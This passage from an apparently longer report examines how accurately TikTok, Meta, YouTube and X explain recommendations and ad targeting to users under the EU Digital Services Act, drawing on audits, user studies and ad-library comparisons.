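Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and TikTok's auditor, KPMG, had trouble with the related question of whether TikTok's options for changing its recommendations really changed them. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, quote KPMG's admission that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence" to assess all of TikTok's changes to its systems during the audit period, which was a broader task than testing one button at one time. They also observe that auditors who admitted such limits tended to reach negative conclusions, while other platforms passed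 their audits on claims with little support. They cite the false comments as a warning that auditors risk "circular validation" if they judge a platform by its own incorrect information.

### Repeating the tests

Solarova and colleagues' 2026 paper reports that TikTok had removed the features Mousavi and colleagues studied, so nobody can now check whether the company corrected its explanations. This does not show that the audit prompted the removal. But Article 27 leaves explanations of individual videos voluntary, so a platform can drop explanations that fail a test instead of fixing them. The commitments the Commission later accepted from TikTok cover its ad library, not its recommended videos, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

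Studies of the feed are also hard to repeat. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months, over five months, reproducing earlier tests of what drives TikTok's recommendations. They had to rewrite the software because TikTok had changed its website, and to deal with ads and live streams in the feed. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) had found that following an account influenced the feed most, but in early 2025 Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos had the most influence.

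TikTok may have changed its algorithm in between, or its recommender may have ignored some of the likes and follows. Mosnar and colleagues requested the data that TikTok held on their automated accounts under the GDPR, and these data suggested the second possibility. On the website, following did not seem to work even for ordinary accounts. If TikTok never registers an action, that action will appear to have no influence. The researchers also found that measuring personalisation differently could lead to completely different conclusions.

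The finding about comments is much less fragile. An unregistered action could explain why TikTok left out something an account had done, but not why it mentioned something the account had never done. The finding also does not depend on a measure of personalisation. The explanations behind the 34% figure were false when TikTok showed them, although the figure may not have held a year later.

Researchers would need TikTok's own records to find out why the explanations were false. Wengeler and colleagues explain that Article 40(4) now lets vetted researchers request non-public data on what a platform recommended and how users interacted with it. If TikTok kept the records from that period, researchers might be able to find out what triggered the phrase about comments.

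## Meta's notices after machine learning took over the choice of audience

When González-Cabañas and co-authors tested Facebook's notices in late 2020, every notice matched the audience the researchers had chosen. Since then, many advertisers have begun leaving most of that choice to Meta, Facebook's parent company, which now offers to find buyers for them. An accurate list of the advertiser's choices may therefore contain almost nothing.

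### How Advantage+ finds an audience

Advantage+ is Meta's name for a group of automated advertising tools. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country and some pictures and text, and Meta's systems decide who sees which version of the ad, where, and at what price. In a fully automated campaign, Meta distributes the budget, picks the placements (such as Instagram or Messenger) and selects the audience. Advantage+ audience, the tool that selects people, matters most for notices.

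When this tool is on, Meta treats most of what the advertiser enters about the audience as only a suggestion. Jon Loomer's *How Advantage+ Audience Works*, a guide for advertisers, explains that Meta can show an ad to men even if the advertiser asked for women, when it expects better results that way. Loomer lists the limits that remain binding as location, minimum age, excluded custom audiences and, in some cases, language. Advertisers cannot set a binding maximum age or gender.

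The model looks for people likely to do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something (a conversion). Castleman and Korolova (2024) report in *Why am I Still Seeing This* that it uses people's past conversions and browsing, and how people the algorithm classes as similar have reacted to ads. For each opportunity to show an ad, one system then narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand, and another ranks them.

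Meta had reasons to automate. In April 2021, Apple began to restrict the tracking that had let Meta follow people from an ad to a purchase. Legal settlements over discriminatory job and housing ads also pressured Meta, which removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024. Castleman and Korolova accept that automated selection may improve privacy if it lets Meta collect less data.

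### A true notice that explains nothing

Suppose a garden centre in Columbus, Ohio, advertises its spring sale. The owner sets the minimum age to 18, leaves the location as the United States, and lets Advantage+ choose who sees the ad within those limits. Nearly everyone who has bought from the shop's website lives within an hour's drive, so the model soon shows the ad mostly to people in and around Columbus. One of them is Ben, who has just moved house and spent an evening looking at lawnmowers on another shop's website. He opens the notice and reads that the garden centre wants to reach people aged 18 and older whose primary location is the United States.

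Both reasons are correct, and together they list all of the owner's criteria. The notice would pass the test that Andreou and colleagues ran on Facebook's first notices. But every other adult user in the country fits the same description, and most of them will never see the ad. If Ben wants fewer ads like this one, he can't tell from the notice what to change.

Facebook's early notices often showed a common criterion and left out an informative one. In Ben's case, the advertiser set no informative criterion, so the notice has none to leave out. Meta could at least tell Ben that the garden centre had let Meta choose the audience. Meta has this information, because advertisers can switch the tool on through a field in its programming interface, but Castleman and Korolova found that notices did not include it.

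Suggestions are harder to report. If the garden centre had suggested people aged 30 to 50, a notice that gave this as a requirement would be incorrect and would puzzle a 60-year-old reader. A notice that omitted the suggestion would leave out something the model may have used. The notice would have to distinguish what the advertiser required from what it suggested.

### Generic notices on local ads

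Castleman and Korolova looked for signs of such notices in early 2024. They recruited 201 Facebook users, who submitted 3,868 ads from their feeds, along with the notices, in three rounds about a week apart. They classed an ad as local if it mentioned a particular town or neighbourhood, gave a local address or phone number, or offered a service tied to a place, such as health care.

Of the notices on local ads, 67% were generic and gave no information beyond age, gender, language and the United States as the location. Another 17% mentioned an interest, and 16% mentioned activity, such as a visit to the advertiser's website.

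The researchers think Advantage+ is a likely cause, but they could only infer its use because they had not bought the ads and did not know what the advertisers had chosen. A national chain of clinics might deliberately target the whole country, and a small shop might pick a broad audience by hand. Some advertisers may also have chosen a town while the notice showed only the country, which would make the notice incomplete.

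There is some reason to take this last possibility seriously. The three shares add up to 100%, which seems to leave no notices whose only specific detail was a town. That would be odd, because a town is the most obvious choice for a local business, and location remains a strict limit under Advantage+. Researchers could test this by buying local ads with different location settings, with Advantage+ on and off, and comparing the notices.

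In *The affordances and limits of automated user-level explanation in Meta's advertising system* (2024), Burgess, Carah and colleagues examined notices on Facebook and Instagram, along with data from the Australian Ad Observatory. They concluded that the explanations do not always match how Meta sells its audience tools to advertisers or how advertisers use them.

### Whether "See less" works

Facebook users can mark an ad topic "See less" in their settings. Facebook promised that they would then get fewer ads about the topic, and that advertisers could no longer target them based on an interest in it. The second promise does little to protect users from advertisers who don't specify any interests.

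Castleman and Korolova tested the control on two topics. They assigned parenting to 110 participants with young children, and body weight control to 91 who had been on a diet and exercised. After the first round, they asked a randomly chosen half of each group to mark the topic "See less". Forty-six people did so for parenting and 28 for weight control. Both numbers are less than half the group, so some people may have dropped out or ignored the request, in which case the comparison would not be fully random.

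Many participants had seen no ads on their topic in the first round. The researchers asked them to visit the websites of advertisers such as Pampers or WeightWatchers, to imitate someone who keeps browsing on a topic after asking for fewer ads about it. They then scored each ad 1 if it was related to the topic, 0.5 if somewhat related and 0 if unrelated. The table gives the average share of related ads, calculated from these scores.

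| Round | Parenting, control group | Parenting, "See less" | Weight control, control group | Weight control, "See less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 13.0% | 16.3% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Just after it | 12.3% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| About a week later | 19.1% | 13.9% | 16.1% | 11.4% |

Castleman and Korolova describe these results as evidence that the control is ineffective. They compared how each person's share changed between the first and last rounds and found no significant difference between the groups. The p-values were 0.229 for parenting and 0.129 for weight control, both above the study's threshold of 0.1. If the control did nothing, chance would still produce a difference at least as large as the one for weight control about 13% of the time.

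But on average, people who used "See less" had better results than the control group for both topics. For parenting, the share of related ads fell by 2.4 percentage points among people who used "See less" and rose by 6.1 points in the control group. For weight control, it rose by 7.6 points with "See less" and 13.2 points without. In the last round, people who had used "See less" saw over a quarter fewer related ads than those who had not.

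The results do not show whether "See less" works. The study may have been too small to detect an effect of this size. Each person submitted only seven ads in the last round, so a single related ad changed that person's share by 14 points. Kaplan and colleagues, who found a clear effect for TikTok's "Not interested" button, collected 400 recommendations for each pair of accounts. On the other hand, the parents who used "See less" had started with more related ads than the control group, so their share might have fallen somewhat anyway.

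The website visits may also have tested more than Facebook's narrower promise covered, since someone who visits the Pampers website may get Pampers ads through retargeting, which Facebook lets people switch off separately. But Facebook also promised fewer ads about the topic, however advertisers reached the user. A week after participants used the control, about one in seven of the ads they saw was still about parenting, or one in nine about weight control. Someone with a history of disordered eating could reasonably call that a failure, even if the share would otherwise have been higher.

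One comparison did pass the researchers' threshold. Among people who used "See less" for parenting, the share of related ads rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45 and fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else. The researchers had identified these women in advance as the group most likely to be new parents. If the difference is real, "See less" worked worst for the people Meta had most reason to regard as parents. But the p-value was 0.085 after correction for multiple tests, and the researchers found no such difference for ads about weight control.

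The notices did little to explain why people kept seeing the ads. The last round contained 222 ads related to the participants' topics, and most of the notices on those ads were generic. For example, a mother who had asked for fewer parenting ads could open the notice on a later one and learn that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States.

### The "Your activity" section

Meta's current notice covers more than the advertiser's choices. In February 2023, Meta added a section called "Your activity", which summarises by topic how a person's behaviour on and off Meta's services "may inform" its machine learning models. Meta's announcement, *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023), gives examples such as liking a post on a friend's page or using a sports website. Ben might read that his activity related to home improvement, which would be much more useful to him than his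 age and country. Castleman and Korolova's categories seem to cover only the advertiser's choices, so their figure of 67% does not measure how often "Your activity" supplied the missing information.

However, "Your activity" is itself the output of machine learning models, which Castleman and Korolova describe as similar to those that influence delivery. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising*, Cai, Shenoy and Gupta (2023) describe the difficulties they faced building the new notice as engineers at Meta. The ad models use extremely complex data and connect activities with ads in ways people do not find intuitive. Meta also chains several models together, and the notice has to appear within one or two seconds, while the user is looking at the ad.

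When the real reason for showing an ad is unintuitive, it is tempting to give a plausible one instead. Suppose the model picked Ben mainly because he browses late at night on an old phone, as many of the garden centre's past customers did. Few readers would accept that as a reason for a garden ad. If the software can only list familiar topics as reasons, it may list "home improvement" instead. Ben would believe it because he did look at lawnmowers, even though that was not the main reason he was shown the ad.

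For "Your activity" to be faithful, the topics it lists must have affected whether the person saw the ad. Meta could check this on a sample of past ads by removing the activity behind a listed topic from the data and running the selection again. If Ben would still have seen the ad without his evening's lawnmower activity, that activity alone was not decisive. Meta would also have to remove topics together, since either of two might have been enough, and remove activity the notice had not mentioned, in case it mattered more. These tests would probably take too long to run while Ben waits, but an auditor working with stored data would have more time.

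Outside researchers could do less. As with TikTok's explanations, they could catch a notice that cited invented activity, but could not confirm that real activity was the reason for an ad. Even a perfect account of Ben's activity would not fully explain the ad, because the model also learns from other people. His neighbours' purchases may have contributed as much as his own browsing.

### The same targeting, different audiences

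Even before Advantage+, Facebook's delivery system could show identically targeted ads to very different audiences. Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to find out who would see them if the targeting was neutral (*Discrimination through optimization*, 2019).

In one experiment, the researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, from lumberjack to lawyer, using five different pictures for each. All the ads ran at the same time, with the same audience and bidding strategy. Facebook told advertisers the gender and region of the people their ads had reached, but not their race. The researchers built their audience from North Carolina's voter records, which include race, and took white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. They could then use the region of the people reached to work out their race.

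In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for ads for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The audience for housing ads was between 51% and 72% Black, depending on the property. Competition from other advertisers cannot explain these differences, because all the ads in each experiment were competing for the same people at the same time.

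Another experiment tested whether the differences came from users' reactions or from Facebook's own predictions. The researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but software could still read the image. When the researchers targeted all adults in the United States, the "male" pictures reached an audience that was 58% men, compared with 44% for the "female" ones. Users could not see any difference between the pictures, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically.

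With a much smaller audience, the corresponding figures were 43% and 39%. The researchers had expected a larger audience to widen the gap, because it gives the delivery system more people to choose from. This matters for Advantage+ because the fewer criteria an advertiser sets, the less there is to put in the notice and the more the outcome depends on delivery.

Full disclosure of the targeting would not have revealed any of this, because the lumber and taxi ads had the same targeting and their notices would have given the same reasons. The difference in their audiences came from the content of the ads and Facebook's predictions about who would respond to it. A single reader could not have noticed the pattern anyway, because it appears only when someone compares the audiences of several ads. Burgess and colleagues make a similar criticism of Meta's notices, which deal with one ad and one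 user at a time.

Ali and colleagues do not claim that their percentages hold for job or housing ads in general. Some of the differences may reflect what people want to see, as the researchers accept for their ads about country music and hip-hop. Meta has since tried to reduce the skew in housing and job ads, so the same experiment might give different figures today. But a list of targeting criteria still could not explain why ads with identical targeting reach different audiences.

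### Automation by 2026

Meta has continued to remove manual options. In January 2025, advertisers could no longer exclude people by detailed attributes such as interests, according to Rijo. In August 2026, Meta also removed their option to exclude placements (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*). But in October it added a feature that lets outside advertising platforms set age ranges and gender for different elements of a campaign (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta offers creative targeting for ads*).

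Meta's automated tools now bring in nearly a third of its ad revenue. In October 2025, Meta (2025) put the annual revenue rate of its fully automated ad tools at over $60 billion. By July 2026, the rate for Advantage+ was over $75 billion, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Meta's total ad revenue in the second quarter was $59.4 billion, or about $238 billion a year. Other campaigns also depend on Meta's models to deliver their ads.

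Meta also changed its models in the second quarter of 2026, when it introduced its Generative Recommender. This system uses language models to analyse an ad's content and a person's preferences together and predict the best ad for that person. Earlier systems scored each possible ad separately. Explaining why Ben was matched with the garden centre could now mean explaining what a language model did, and language models' explanations of their own reasoning are not always correct.

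Meta has announced much smaller changes to its notices. Pavón's updates to the 2023 announcement extend the same version to Instagram's main feed in October 2023, Stories in May 2024 and Reels in April 2025. In July 2026, Meta introduced new tags that show users which ads contain AI-generated elements, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads*. Ben can learn from these tags whether AI made the picture of the lawn, but not whether AI chose him to see the ad.

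## Notices on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X under the Digital Services Act

Castleman and Korolova studied Facebook's notices in the United States, where the DSA does not apply. Benzaamia and colleagues collected notices in Germany, where it does. Theirs was the first audit to compare several platforms after the duty to show notices took effect. They found specific reasons on Facebook and Instagram, vague ones on YouTube, and a mix of both on X. It is much harder to tell from the notices whether the reasons were true than whether they were specific.

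### Notices from volunteers in Germany

The notices came from volunteers who had installed Who Targets Me, a browser extension that monitors online ads, especially political ones. When it detects an ad, it opens the notice as a user would and copies the text. The 48,511 notices consist of 38,011 from Facebook, the oldest from September 2017, and 3,500 each from Instagram, YouTube and X. To compare the platforms, the researchers randomly sampled 500 notices per platform per month from September 2024 to March 2025, all from volunteers who had seen at least 20 ads.

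People who install such an extension probably care more about advertising and privacy than most Germans do. A browser extension also misses anything people see in a phone app. The percentages may therefore not match what an average user sees. This matters less when comparing how the platforms word their reasons, because each platform builds its notices from stock phrases.

### Four tests of "meaningful information"

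Benzaamia and colleagues turned Article 26 and recital 68 into four tests:

- Granularity is the level of detail, scored as broad ("your age") or precise ("aged 18–24").
- Attribution concerns who chose the criterion. A notice can name the advertiser, name the platform's algorithm, or leave the matter open, as in "This ad is based on your interests".
- The data source is where the information about the user came from: the user's own profile, activity on the platform, tracking elsewhere, or a list the advertiser uploaded.
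- Accuracy means that a notice is both complete and correct about the reasons that materially contributed to the ad's delivery.

Software sorted the phrases in each notice into seven kinds of targeting, such as demographic targeting or retargeting, and then scored their wording by searching for expressions such as "from your profile" or "the advertiser chose". The results are therefore shares of phrases, and one notice can contain several phrases.

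This method works for the first three tests but not for accuracy, because matching text patterns can't show whether a reason is true. TikTok's false explanation "You commented on similar videos" would have done well on the data-source test because it refers to the user's activity on the platform.

A platform could also object that Article 26 does not mention data sources or who chose a parameter. The researchers' reading that notices should cover both is reasonable, because the article requires platforms to tell people how to change the parameters where changes are possible. If Anna wants to stop seeing sofa ads, it helps to know whether the platform inferred her interest from her clicks or the shop uploaded her email address. But a low score on these two tests is weaker evidence of a breach than a notice that gives no real parameters.

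### Detailed wording on Meta's platforms, vague wording on YouTube

| Share of phrases that | Facebook | Instagram | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used precise wording | 98.58% | 99.6% | about 1% | 76.8% |
| Attributed the choice to the platform | not available | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| Gave a data source | 84.3% of those assessed | 72% | about 15% | about 15% |

On YouTube, 98.9% of the phrases were broad. A user might read "Your age", "Your parental status" or "Your activity" without being told which age, status or activity was meant. Some notices could include three versions of the same reason, such as "Google's estimation of your interests" and "Google's estimation of areas of your interest". About 69% of YouTube's phrases concerned time or location, such as Google's estimate of the user's approximate location.

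X's lower score for precision is partly due to the kinds of targeting its notices mentioned. On Facebook, Instagram and X, the researchers scored every phrase about custom or lookalike audiences as broad, because it left out details such as whether the advertiser had uploaded email addresses or phone numbers. Such phrases made up about 14.5% of the total on X but less than 2% on each of Meta's platforms, which accounts for more than half of the gap between X and Meta. Most of the rest comes from retargeting, which X, unlike Meta, described vaguely.

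Instagram separated the advertiser's choices from Meta's inferences most clearly. It listed 56% of phrases under "Advertiser choices" and presented 33% as inferences from the user's activity. For lookalike audiences, Meta's notices explained that the advertiser had supplied a group of customers and that Meta had used its technology to find similar people. On YouTube, 84% of phrases did not identify who was responsible.

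X named the advertiser in 88.6% of phrases, typically in sentences like "The advertiser wants to reach people who are older than 21 years". No phrase mentioned X's own algorithm. The attribution looks clear but omits X's role in delivering the ad, so a reader would conclude that the advertiser alone had determined who saw it.

Facebook's data-source figure is uncertain because the researchers could match only 52.3% of its explanations to a source. Of those, 84.3% stated that source, so the share across all of Facebook's explanations could be anywhere from 44% to 92%. On Instagram, most of the phrases that gave a source referred to activity on Meta's services. Few notices on any platform mentioned tracking on other websites, although these companies do a great deal of it.

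### Precise wording can still be incomplete or false

Instagram's 99.6% measures only whether Meta filled in a value, such as an age range or a place, not whether the value was right or whether Meta left out other reasons.

The notice Ben saw about the garden centre's ad, which said that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States, would count as entirely precise, as would a German notice about people "with their main location in Germany". Phrases of this kind, about demographics, time or location, made up about 65% of the phrases in Instagram's notices and 89% in Facebook's, although the researchers advise caution about the Facebook figure because the extension only partially captured Facebook's notices.

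Precise wording can also be wrong. Some of Facebook's early notices named a city the advertiser had never chosen, which would still count as precise under the audit's rules. YouTube's "Your age" tells the reader little but may be true.

Benzaamia and colleagues also compared the notices with the platforms' ad libraries and found many mismatches, but a mismatch alone does not show which of the two is wrong. They tested the notices' accuracy most directly in an experiment on YouTube.

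### Four profiles and eleven ads on YouTube

The researchers wanted to compare the notices that users with different privacy settings see for the same ad. They chose ads triggered by search terms, because a tester can type the same words on every profile. An interest-based ad would have been less suitable, since a new profile has no interests to match.

They used four profiles with no previous activity:

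| Profile | Ad personalisation | Search history | Reason given for the shared ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not logged in | None | None | Time of day and general location |
| Logged in | Off | Not specified | Time of day and general location |
| Logged in | On | Off | Time of day and general location |
| Logged in | On | On | Included search terms |

The researchers ran searches such as "Online Banking" and "Rent a car" on each profile. Across 60 searches, they found 11 ads that appeared on all four profiles with the same advertiser, campaign and web address parameters. For these ads, the notice mentioned search terms only on the profile with both personalisation and search history switched on.

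Benzaamia and colleagues conclude that YouTube probably used search terms for all the profiles but disclosed this in only some of the notices. If so, three of the four notices for each ad were incomplete, and the people who had chosen the most privacy got the least complete explanation.

### Could all four notices have been true?

The researchers controlled the searches and the users' settings, but they had not bought the 11 ads, so they did not know what targeting the advertisers had chosen.

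Suppose a car rental company's campaign can reach people either because they search for a rental car or because they are in Germany in the evening. Google might have reached the profile with search history through its stored searches, and the other three through time and location. All four notices would then be true, even though the reasons for showing the same ad differed.

The choice of ads makes this more plausible. The researchers kept only ads that reached every profile, which favoured campaigns with broad audiences, and those are the most likely to reach people in more than one way. The consistency across 11 ads doesn't rule it out either, because if Google uses searches for advertising only when users let it store them, the same profile would differ from the others every time.

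Google can match an ad to words someone has just typed without a stored history. Zard and colleagues, two of whom worked on the audit, state that the search terms triggered the ads. They also report that the short notices cited age, whereas the audit listed time of day. Neither account describes a control profile that searched for something unrelated. If such a profile had seen the same ads, time and location might have been enough to trigger them for everyone, and the notice that cited search terms would have been the incorrect one.

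The researchers' explanation is the most likely of these, but the experiment does not prove it. It does show that YouTube gave different reasons for the same ad. Unless the real reasons differed in the same way, at least one notice was incomplete or incorrect.

A researcher could settle this by buying a campaign aimed only at people who search for a particular phrase and checking the notices on all four profiles. If the notices on the three private profiles still read "time of day and general location", they would be incomplete. This might happen because the software that writes the notices looks up search terms in the user's history and finds nothing there when history is off. If so, Google could fix it by taking the term from the current search.

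According to Benzaamia and colleagues, earlier work by Medjkoune, Goga and Sénéchal (2023) found that YouTube's notices did not disclose when advertisers had picked the specific videos on which their ads appeared. This omission can matter more than a missing age range. Zard and colleagues give the example of a health supplement advertised on videos titled "Coping with depression". The advertiser reaches people who may be depressed without using any personal data about them. A viewer whose notice mentions only time and location cannot tell that the advertiser chose the video for its subject.

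### Facebook's notices from 2017 to 2025

The longer Facebook record covers seven and a half years. From 2017 to 2019, its notices listed criteria much as advertisers saw them in Facebook's ad-buying tool, with values such as "people aged 25–40 living in Berlin". They usually attributed these criteria to the advertiser. About 60% referred to data that users had provided and 30% to their activity on Facebook.

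After Facebook's 2019 update, the notices covered more kinds of targeting, including video views, app use, education and employer. They also distinguished less clearly between the advertiser's targeting and Facebook's own optimisation. A phrase such as "based on activity such as liking pages or clicking on ads" could describe either. Most explanations still referred to information users had stated, but they often left out whether Facebook had also used users' activity or an advertiser's list.

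In 2023, Meta added a "Your activity" section, with phrases such as "You have interacted with ads about travel". This made it easier to tell the advertiser's choices from Meta's. But Benzaamia and colleagues conclude that the notices became less detailed and less open about where the data came from, as broad topics replaced individual attributes.

The audit's precision measure does not capture this decline. It counts "travel" as a value, just as it counts "aged 25–40", so phrases about interests score 100% throughout the period. The conclusion depends instead on which kinds of reasons appeared and disappeared, and the paper is not fully consistent about this. According to the text, Meta removed values such as employer and education, but the accompanying list of data fields shows both continuing until 2025. The shift towards topics is better supported than the loss of any particular attribute.

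It is also hard to tell how much of the change the DSA caused. The researchers link the redesign to the Act, but Meta announced it six months before the Act began to apply to the largest services. Meta may have been preparing for the new duty, or responding to the automation of its ad system, which had left less to report in the advertiser's half of the notice. Changes to Facebook's interface also sometimes interrupted the collection, leaving gaps in the record.

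### IAB Europe's standard texts

Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X run their own advertising systems, so each can look up the settings behind an ad. In December, IAB Europe (2025) released ready-made notice texts for smaller platforms that depend on intermediaries for this information. The texts cover the three signals in the industry's standard and are available in 24 languages, with an "easy-to-read" version of each.

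The text for profiling mentions unnamed groups that the user resembles and gives purchase intentions, gender and occupation as examples of what online activity can reveal. These are things a company might infer, not the reasons the user was shown this ad.

The easy-to-read version may attribute a judgement to the wrong party. It says that the advertiser "thinks you are similar to the people who buy" its products, but an intermediary may have used a model to make that judgement without the advertiser knowing anything about the reader.

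The text for basic advertising is also confusing. IAB Europe defines this signal as not based on the user's behaviour, but the easy-to-read text describes the advertiser as wanting to reach "a specific group of people", such as people who watch football matches online. If Anna sees an ad for football boots on a page about football, the text makes this contextual ad sound as if someone had profiled her. Under Recital 68, the notice should distinguish contextual ads from those based on profiling.

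### Whether generic wording satisfies Article 26

IAB Europe's *DSA Transparency Approach Summary* (2023) defends the three broad signals on practical grounds. Companies describe their targeting in thousands or even millions of different terms, and sending these details along the chain raises privacy and commercial concerns. The association expected that notices would probably need more detail in future, but it wanted that detail to describe the kind of data used, such as its general source, rather than the user's actual characteristics.

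Zard and colleagues answer that the industry already sends such characteristics along the same chain to target ads. They see no good reason why companies can send the 1,559 audience segments in an IAB taxonomy to choose an ad but not to explain it. A shared list would not cover every company's private categories, but it weakens the argument that there are too many terms to communicate.

The privacy concern is more serious. The EDPB's draft guidelines, which Zard and colleagues quote, warned that the information in a notice is often personal data, because it can reveal what someone likes or has looked at. Passing it through several companies could give each of them another chance to collect it. The digital rights network EDRi proposes technical protections such as encryption, which would let intermediaries forward the explanation without reading it and protect the user without making the notice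 vague.

None of these difficulties explains YouTube's wording, because Google runs the advertising system, knows which age range an advertiser has selected, and is already showing the notice to the person concerned. Google's *Supporting the Digital Services Act (DSA)* says the "About This Ad" page includes "the primary targeting parameters used". On YouTube, that seems to mean naming a parameter without giving its value. Google also tells companies that buy ads through its bidding system that they can base their "meaningful information" on IAB Europe's parameters.

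The best legal argument for notices that name only "age" is that Article 26 requires the main parameters, of which age is one, and asks for concise information. But the parameter must be one "used to determine the recipient", and an advertiser that wants people aged 18 to 24 uses that range to exclude everyone else. Benzaamia and colleagues argue that phrases such as "based on your activity" comply only formally, because a reasonable user could not understand or contest how their data is used.

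Their argument is convincing for profiled ads. Recital 68 calls for "the main profiling criteria", and a statement that profiling took place doesn't include any. Generic wording also gives users only crude control. As Zard and colleagues point out, the industry's system lets people refuse profiling altogether but not correct the interest or group a company has assigned to them. But for an ad shown to everyone in Germany, a short general notice may cover everything there is to explain.

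### No known ruling on accuracy

The trade outlet PPC Land's timeline of advertising enforcement under the Act lists no case up to December 2025 about the accuracy of notices. It lists a fine against X, partly over its ad library, and preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over researchers' access to data and other transparency mechanisms. The timeline is not an official register, so it may omit less prominent national cases.

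The European Commission's *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026), a study published in October, finds gaps in the EU's advertising rules. It concludes that the DSA has so far failed to increase transparency about how well large platforms prevent harm from their advertising systems. This conclusion concerns the regime as a whole and does not establish that any particular notice was false.

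Privacy regulators have not set a standard for the detail or accuracy of these explanations either. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) became final in September, but the board does not enforce the DSA. The EDPB's consultation report (2026) lists two changes to the section on Article 26, and neither sets such a standard. One is a footnote about automated decisions. The other clarifies that "legal obligation" is the most appropriate legal basis for processing personal data to comply with Article 26(1), so a platform does not need Anna's separate consent to use her data to explain an ad to her.

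## Public ad libraries: tests of accuracy, and enforcement

A person who opens a notice usually has nothing to compare it with, but the public libraries that Article 39 of the DSA requires provide a second account of the same ad. Suppose Anna's notice says that the furniture shop wanted to reach people interested in home furnishing, while the library entry lists only Berlin. At least one of the two must be incomplete or incorrect.

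A library can also record exclusions, which notices cannot reveal to the people excluded, and it lets researchers compare hundreds of ads at once.

Benzaamia and colleagues compared the notices they collected in Germany between September 2024 and March 2025 with the ad libraries of Meta, Google and X.

### Finding the same ad twice

The comparison was difficult to start because the libraries have no stable identifier linking an ad a user has seen to its entry. For Meta, the researchers used ad numbers that the browser extension had recorded. For X, they looked up each advertiser, downloaded its file and searched for the promoted post's number. For Google, they searched advertisers' pages for thumbnail images whose web addresses contained the ad's video number.

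The researchers matched 580 ads for Meta and 1,458 for X. For Google, they matched only 189 of the 3,500 YouTube ads in the sample, so Google's results come from a small and probably unrepresentative group of ads.

Some ads could not be matched because Meta's library had no entry for them. This was true of 170 of the 351 Facebook ads with a valid number, compared with 39 of 438 on Instagram. The researchers searched within a year of the ads' appearance, when Meta should still have been keeping the entries, but could not determine why they were missing.

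### What the libraries left out

For each matched ad, the researchers counted a reason as missing if the notice gave a type of reason, such as an interest, and the library entry listed nothing of that type. They did not count types that appeared only in the library, because a notice may properly list only the criteria that its recipient met. The table gives the number of missing reasons out of the total in the notices, calculated from the paper's percentages.

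| Kind of reason in the notice | Google | X | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 of 189 | 0 of 1,427 | 0 of 565 |
| Age, gender and other demographics | none in notices | 4 of 1,064 | 0 of 580 |
| Interests and behaviour | 33 of 79 | 175 of 257 | 422 of 422 |
| Uploaded customer list | 0 of 1 | 409 of 440 | 5 of 5 |
| Lookalike audience | 41 of 41 | 429 of 432 | 15 of 15 |
| Retargeting | none in notices | 57 of 84 | 11 of 11 |
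| Time of day | 131 of 131 | none in notices | none in notices |
| Content or keywords | none in notices | 0 of 9 | none in notices |
| All reasons | 205 of 441 (46.5%) | 1,074 of 3,713 (28.9%) | 453 of 1,598 (28.3%) |

Google's library appears to be by far the worst, largely because it has no field for the time of day, which accounts for 131 of its 205 missing reasons. Without those 131, the share of reasons missing falls to 24%. Google could argue that people who watch videos in the evening are not a "particular group" of recipients, and that Article 39 therefore does not require it to disclose this targeting.

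X's and Meta's libraries, on the other hand, look more complete than they are, because most of the reasons in the two platforms' notices were about location or demographics, which both libraries record. Of the other reasons, X's library omitted 88% and Meta's omitted all of them, since it gives only age, gender and location. A researcher could learn from Meta's library that an advertiser targeted women over 30 in Munich, but not that the advertiser had uploaded a list of their email addresses.

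Meta could argue that it does not have to fill the largest gap, because Article 39 covers only the groups an advertiser intended to reach. On Instagram, the notices presented 97% of phrases about interests and behaviour as Meta's own inferences, not as the advertiser's choices. Recital 95 also calls for delivery criteria, but it is not binding. Meta cannot make the same argument about customer lists and lookalike audiences, which advertisers chose themselves.

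Every age range and gender that Meta's library recorded matched the notice. In 17% of the matched Instagram ads, the library gave a more precise location than the notice did, for example "Bielefeld, Germany" where the notice referred to people with their main location in Germany. Benzaamia and colleagues do not regard this as a problem. But Castleman and Korolova's American study left open whether notices on local ads were generic because the targeting was broad or because the notices left out the town. At least on Instagram in Germany, Meta sometimes left out the town.

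X's library, by contrast, lists detailed values, including the groups an advertiser excluded, but doesn't label them. "Computer games", for example, might be an interest, a topic or a keyword. The researchers had to sort these terms by rules of thumb, treating hashtags as keywords and account names as a sign of lookalike targeting. By these rules, 991 library entries used content or keywords, but only nine notices mentioned them. Some of those terms may have been interests that the rules misclassified, in which case X's library omitted less than the table suggests.

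The values also differed. One notice cited an interest in "luxury" where the library listed luxury cruises, Louis Vuitton and Gucci, though "luxury" could be a summary of those. Another cited an interest in data centres where the library listed laptop computers and desktops. The researchers wonder whether X's software changed the advertiser's criteria to improve the campaign.

### A campaign aimed only at France

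To test Google's library, Benzaamia and colleagues bought an ad on YouTube. Google requires advertisers to choose a location, so they chose France. They left every other setting open and let Google's software select who would see the ad. The library entry presented "Geographical location", "Demographical information" and "Contextual signals" as the advertiser's choices, although the researchers had chosen only the location.

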